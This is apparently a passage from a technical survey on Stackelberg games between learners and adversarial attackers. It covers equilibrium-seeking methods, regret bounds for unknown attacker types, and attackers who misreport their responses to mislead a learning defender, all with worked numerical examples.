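Even with exact attacks, a point where the slope is zero may not be an equilibrium. In the one-feature example, the learner's loss has three stationary points when the attacker alters 90% of the data.

| Weight θ | Type of stationary point | Learner's loss |
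|---|---|---|
| 0.634 | Lowest loss (the Stackelberg equilibrium) | 0.014 |
| −0.27 | Local maximum | 1.28 |
| −1.23 | Local minimum | 0.57 |

A learner that starts at θ = −0.5 and takes small steps ends at θ = −1.23. Its loss there is about 40 times the equilibrium loss and more than twice the 0.225 it would get by ignoring the attacker and using θ = 1.

Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2024), in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, use a stricter definition for games with one follower. In a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, both slopes are zero and both players' costs curve upwards, with the leader's cost measured along the follower's response. This definition excludes the local maximum at −0.27 but not the poor local minimum at −1.23. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm* (2026) presents a method designed to reject stationary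 points that fail such curvature tests, though it too can guarantee only a local equilibrium. In 500 trials on nonconvex games, it found a valid local equilibrium every time, in a median of 26 iterations, compared with 456 for the fastest other methods that also always succeeded.

### Methods with weaker assumptions

Some recent methods need only monotonicity, which is the same condition with μ = 0. The spam game satisfies it at a = 1. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico, 2026) adds a small strongly convex term to the followers' game and shrinks it towards zero. If the term is (β/2)(y₁² + y₂²), each spammer sends x/(2 + β) and H_y is invertible again. As β shrinks, the volumes approach the even split, which is the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squares.

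Without such a rule, descent may never settle. If the spammers split the work evenly at a = 1, the provider's best openness is 1, and if one spammer sends everything, the best openness is 0.5. If the spammers kept switching between the two, the provider would move back and forth. Cianchi and colleagues show the same problem in another game. They also show that even when the followers have a rule for choosing an equilibrium, a leader can settle at the wrong point if it ignores how its own choice affects the outcome.

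In their application, the leader manages an energy community and can offer its members the extra term as an incentive. An email provider cannot offer spammers this incentive. It could add the term to a simulation, but it would then be assuming the even split, the best equilibrium for the provider.

Other work weakens the assumptions for a single follower. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) notes that if the follower's cost is merely convex, the leader's cost can jump and may have no stationary point. For example, a follower who minimises −xy with y between 0 and 1 switches from y = 0 to y = 1 as x becomes positive. The paper instead assumes uniform convexity, which allows costs as flat near the minimum as y⁴ but still guarantees a single best response. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) requires convexity everywhere but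 a stronger curvature condition only near the solution. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under the Uniform Polyak–Łojasiewicz Condition* (2025) drops convexity and allows several equally good responses, as long as the follower's cost is steep wherever it is well above its minimum. This condition rules out poor local optima, which are common when attackers search for ways to fool a network.

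Ho and colleagues come closest to covering several followers with neural networks. They assume strong monotonicity only around each local equilibrium and start each search for an equilibrium from the previous solution. If the first solution is accurate and the leader's steps are small enough, the method follows one local equilibrium as it moves. For auctions, they could start from a familiar design with truthful bids, but a learner facing attackers has no such starting point. The local equilibrium it follows may also not be the one that real attackers reach.

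When a game has several learners and several attackers, each learner needs its own gradient through the attackers' joint response. *A Regularized Nikaido-Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (2026) treats this case, but computing the gradient of that response still requires second derivatives and a matrix inverse.

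## Learning a defence when attackers' goals are unknown

All the methods so far need the attackers' costs, or at least the probability of each attacker type. A learner rarely has this information when it first deploys a model, but it usually plays many rounds. For example, new spam campaigns arrive every day, and an email provider can adjust its filter in response.

### Regret

A learner that tries out different commitments will sometimes use bad ones. Regret measures the cost as the difference between what the best fixed commitment would have earned and what the learner earned. If U(x) is the expected payoff of commitment x, x* is the best commitment and xₜ is the one the learner uses in round t, then

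regret after T rounds = Σₜ (U(x*) − U(xₜ)).

In the game with classifiers A and B, suppose strong and mild attackers are equally likely. Using A with probability q = 0.4 gives an expected accuracy of 0.64, and q = 0.5 gives 0.625. A learner who uses q = 0.5 in 20 of the first 100 rounds and q = 0.4 in the others has a regret of 20 × 0.015 = 0.3.

An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret that grows in proportion to √T meets this condition, because four times as many rounds only double it. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average stays the same however many rounds the learner plays.

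### Several attackers whose types the learner sees

Personnat and colleagues study repeated play of their game with L models, n attackers, K attacker types and A attacks. The learner knows what each type wants but not how common each type is. The types in each round come from the same distribution, and the attackers do not affect one another.

In the easier version, the learner finds out every attacker's type after each round. It then uses the mixture of models that would have done best against all the attackers seen so far.

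For one attacker with two types and payoffs between 0 and 1, the learner's regret over T rounds is at most 2√T on average. After s rounds, the observed frequency of a type differs from its true probability by at most 1/(2√s) on average. The learner misjudges the payoff of any mixture by at most that much, so its chosen mixture falls short of the best by at most twice that, or 1/√s. Adding up these shortfalls, and allowing a loss of 1 in the first round, gives the bound. After 10,000 rounds the bound is 200, or 0.02 per round.

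With more attackers, this argument must cover every combination of types. Two attackers with two types each have four combinations, and the bound becomes 2√(3T), or 346 after 10,000 rounds. Ten attackers with three types each have 59,049 combinations, and the bound gives no useful guarantee for the first 236,000 rounds.

Personnat and colleagues proved that the same algorithm does much better than this when there are many attackers and few models. The learner only needs to know how well each mixture performs, not how often each combination occurs, and it can estimate this from past rounds even if most combinations have never appeared. The estimates have to be accurate for all mixtures at once. This is possible because the mixtures fall into a limited number of regions, and the attackers' responses stay the same within each region. The resulting bound grows only with the logarithm of the number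 of attackers.

### Learning from attacks alone

A learner often sees the attacks but not the attackers' types. How much the learner can infer about a type from an attack depends on its commitment. In the game with A and B, the two types use different attacks only when q is between 0.4 and 0.5, so the learner can identify the attacker's type from an attack only in that range.

For this harder version, Personnat and colleagues treat each region as a single option. Attack frequencies are the same throughout a region, so attacks observed under one mixture help the learner estimate the payoff of every other mixture there. For each region, the algorithm takes the best estimated payoff and adds a bonus of √(4(L + 1) log(3T)/N), where N is the number of rounds it has spent in the region. It then plays the region with the highest total. The bonus makes the learner return to regions it has seldom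 played.

A second algorithm learns about the combinations of types instead of the regions. The table compares the bounds for ten attackers, three types, two attacks and two models after 10,000 rounds. It leaves out constant factors, which the paper does not state.

| What the learner sees | Regret grows with | Multiple of √T |
|---|---|---|
| Types | √(LT log(nKAT)) | 5.2 |
| Types, which are independent | √(nKT) | 5.5 |
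| Types, counting every combination | √(KⁿT) | 243 |
| Attacks, learning by region | √(nᴸKᴸA²ᴸLT log T) | 515 |
| Attacks, learning by combination | Kⁿ√T log T | 544,000 |

With payoffs between 0 and 1, regret after T = 10,000 rounds is at most 10,000, or 100√T, so the last three bounds guarantee nothing at that point. The figure of 515 is too pessimistic for this game because the formula allows for 14,400 regions and the game has at most 31. With 31 regions, the multiple of √T would be about 24.

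No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(min(L, nK)T), even if it sees the types. This lower bound matches the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors when types are independent. When types are correlated, a gap remains between the lower and upper bounds if the number of models is between nK and Kⁿ, although Personnat and colleagues describe their bounds for visible types as tight in all parameters.

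If the attackers affect one another, only the bounds √(nKT) and √(KⁿT) still hold, and they require the learner to observe the attackers' types and be able to compute the equilibrium of the followers' subgame. The other bounds require each attacker to respond only to the learner.

### Unknown payoffs

The learner may not even know what each possible type of attacker wants. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, with one attacker whose type changes from round to round. They prove that if the learner sees only the attacks, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If the learner also sees the attacker's type after each round, regret can again grow roughly with √T.

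The problem is easier if the single attacker's payoffs never change, because the learner can probe the attacker with different commitments. The number of probes needed is the sample complexity. Against the strong type, for example, q = 0 leads to attack 2 and q = 1 leads to attack 1. By repeatedly trying the midpoint and keeping the half of the interval where the attack changes, the learner locates the switching point to within 0.001 in ten more probes.

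With more models, the boundaries between regions are flat surfaces in several dimensions. The learner has to find enough points on each boundary to determine it, then check the corners of the regions. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, give an algorithm whose number of probes grows, apart from logarithms, at most with

A²(L⁷b log(1/ζ) + B),

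where b is the number of bits in each payoff, ζ is the permitted chance of failure, and B is the number of ways to choose L items from L + A. For two models and ten attacks, B is 66. For 30 of each, it is more than 10¹⁷. An earlier lower bound shows that exponential growth is unavoidable when both numbers increase.

An earlier algorithm worked only if an attacker with several equally good responses chose whichever one helped the algorithm finish. Bacchiocchi and colleagues removed this requirement by probing just inside each corner instead of at it.

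### Attackers who change from round to round

Attackers may also vary in ways that no fixed distribution describes. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one attacks (its intensity) can all change arbitrarily. The paper constructs a sequence of attackers against which a natural learning rule keeps losing however long it runs.

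The example has two targets. The defender covers target 1 with probability w and target 2 with probability 1 − w. It gains ¼ for stopping an attack on target 1, gains 1 for stopping one on target 2, and loses ¼ for every attack that succeeds. Attackers get nothing from a covered target. Type 1 gets ½ from an uncovered target 1 and 1 from an uncovered target 2, and type 2 gets the reverse. With intensity 1, a type 1 attacker therefore prefers target 1 if w is below 1/3, and a type 2 attacker prefers it if w is below 2/3. The table shows the defender's expected payoff from each attacker, with ties broken in the defender's favour.

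| Coverage of target 1 | Type 1, one target | Type 2, one target | Either type, both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1/3 | 7/12 | −1/12 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 1 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

Two attackers arrive in each round, and the sequence repeats every three rounds. In each round, the defender plays the commitment that would have done best against the attackers seen so far, choosing w = 0 when 0 and 1/3 are tied.

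| Round | Attackers | Payoff for w = 0 | Payoff for w = 1/3 | Defender plays | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Types 1 and 2, both targets each | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Type 1, one target; type 2, both | 0.5 | 1.083 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Type 2, one target; type 2, both | 0.5 | 0.417 | 1/3 | 0.417 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 2.5 | | 2.417 |

After round 1, w = 0 looks better, but w = 1/3 does better in round 2. That makes w = 1/3 look better, but w = 0 does better in round 3. The two are then tied again, and the cycle repeats. Either fixed commitment earns 2.5 per cycle, so the defender's regret grows by 1/12 every three rounds, or T/36 over T rounds.

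The same rule works well for Personnat and colleagues when the learner sees the attackers' types, but it fails here because the attackers arrive in an order chosen to defeat it. The loss is only about 3% of the payoff. In another of the paper's examples, with just one attacker per round, the defender loses at least 7/12 every six rounds, which is 3.5 times as much per round.

The defender can avoid this by being less predictable. Before round t, it adds a random number between 0 and √t/δ, where δ is a constant, to its count of each combination of type and intensity. It then plays the best commitment for the altered counts. The random numbers can change the choice between nearly tied commitments, but a commitment that is steadily better soon builds a lead too large for them to overturn. In the example, a defender who chose between w = 0 and w = 1/3 by coin toss in every round would average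 2.5 per cycle and have no expected regret.

The guarantee requires the attackers' number, types and intensities in each round to be settled before the defender makes its private random draw. They may depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds. With at most C attackers per round, K types and intensities up to F, expected regret is then at most

4CF√(K(F + 1)T).

In the example, C, K and F are all 2, so the bound is 39.2√T. After 10,000 rounds the bound is 3,919, while the predictable rule loses 278 on the bad sequence. The bound falls below the predictable rule's loss, T/36, only after about two million rounds. Actual regret may be far lower because the bound covers every possible sequence, but the bound does not show that randomising helps in the short run.

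A defender who sees only the number of attacks on each target can also keep its regret proportional to √T, provided the whole sequence of attackers is fixed before play begins. The method works because the payoffs of a few commitments determine those of the rest. In the payoff table, for example, the payoff for w = 2/3 is always one third of the payoff for w = 0, minus the payoff for w = 1. The defender can therefore learn about 2/3 by sometimes playing 0 and 1, without identifying the attackers.

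### Attackers who mislead the learner

The attackers in that sequence still respond honestly to each commitment. An attacker who expects the learner to adapt may do better by responding falsely. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a single attacker can gain this way.

In one example, the learner gets a payoff of 1 if it uses model A and the attacker uses attack 1, and 0 otherwise. Attack 1 gives the attacker 1 against model B and 0 against model A, while attack 2 always gives it α, say 0.2. If the learner uses A with probability x, the attacker's expected payoff from attack 1 is 1 − x, so an honest attacker uses it as long as x is at most 0.8. The learner discovers this and sets x = 0.8, which gives the learner 0.8 and the attacker 0.2 on average.

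Now suppose the attacker behaves as if attack 2 were worth 0.9 and switches to it whenever x exceeds 0.1. The learner concludes that it must set x = 0.1. The attacker then uses attack 1 and gets 0.9, while the learner gets 0.1.

Low regret does not protect the learner here, because the learner compares its commitments using the responses the attacker chose to show, and x = 0.1 is the best choice given those responses. According to *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), an attacker who knows the learner's payoffs can likewise steer a learner that uses a no-regret algorithm to an outcome the attacker prefers. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) shows that, in certain games, a learner can also exploit a learning attacker by making one attack look profitable and then changing the defence.

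Birmpas and colleagues proved that an attacker can induce almost any outcome that gives the learner at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the attacker does. An attacker who knows the learner's payoffs can also compute the best deception in polynomial time. In the example, the maximin payoff is 0, so the attacker can take nearly everything. In a zero-sum game, the learner already gets only its maximin payoff, so the attacker gains nothing by deceiving it. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) reports that in security games, under mild assumptions, the attacker's best deception is to pretend that the game is zero-sum.

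An attacker can also hide its type. In the game with classifiers A and B, a strong attacker could use attack 2 at q = 0.45, as a mild one would. This temporarily raises the learner's accuracy from 0.53 to 0.58. But a learner convinced that the attacker is mild moves to q = 0.5, where the strong attacker can reduce accuracy to 0.50 instead of 0.56. A learner who measured its own accuracy would soon notice the deception, because a mild attacker would leave accuracy at 0.75.

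### Defences against deception

A learner could look for responses that no consistent set of payoffs would explain. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020, preprint) note that this might expose a careless attacker. A careful attacker can still achieve the same result with responses that fit an invented payoff table.

Another defence, which Birmpas and colleagues credit to earlier work, is to commit in advance to a strategy for each payoff table the attacker might imitate. Suppose attack 2 is worth either 0.2 or 0.9 to the attacker, with equal probability. A learner that adapts to the attacker's behaviour gets 0.1 in both cases, because the attacker always behaves as if the value were 0.9. A learner that commits to x = 0.8 whatever the attacker does gets 0.8 or 0, an average of 0.4, which is close to the 0.45 it would average by adapting to an honest attacker. The plan is easy to write down only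 if there are finitely many tables.

A patient learner can also exploit an attacker's impatience. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* describes a framework in which a leader who values all rounds equally induces truthful responses from a follower who discounts the future. In the example, the attacker loses 0.65 by responding falsely at x = 0.15, then gains an extra 0.7 per round once the learner is deceived. Suppose one false response is enough to deceive the learner, and the attacker values each round 90% as much as the one before. If the learner waits 23 rounds before acting on what it saw, the attacker's future gain is worth only 0.62, which is less than it loses by lying. But waiting also delays the learner's response to honest attackers.

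### Deception by several attackers

The results on unknown payoffs and on deceiving a learning leader all concern a single attacker. The regret bounds for several attackers assume each one responds honestly to the current commitment. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* mentions work by Kolumbus and Nisan on players who manipulate simultaneously, but none of these papers gives a learner a guarantee against several deceptive attackers.

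Extending the example suggests that other attackers can either limit a deception or make it worse. Suppose two attackers both get 0.2 from attack 2, and the learner's payoff is the sum over both. If only one of them pretends that attack 2 is worth 0.9, the learner earns 0.8 from the honest attacker by keeping x = 0.8, but only 0.2 from the two together by setting x = 0.1, so it does better to ignore the pretence. The highest value a lone deceiver can usefully claim is just under 0.6, or just under 0.28 if there are nine honest attackers instead of one.

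But if one attacker claims 0.6, the other can gain by claiming almost 0.8, after which the first can claim almost 0.9. Each claim roughly halves the remaining distance to 1, and the learner's payoff falls towards zero. The attackers do not need to coordinate, because each one's lie lets the other gain from a bigger lie.
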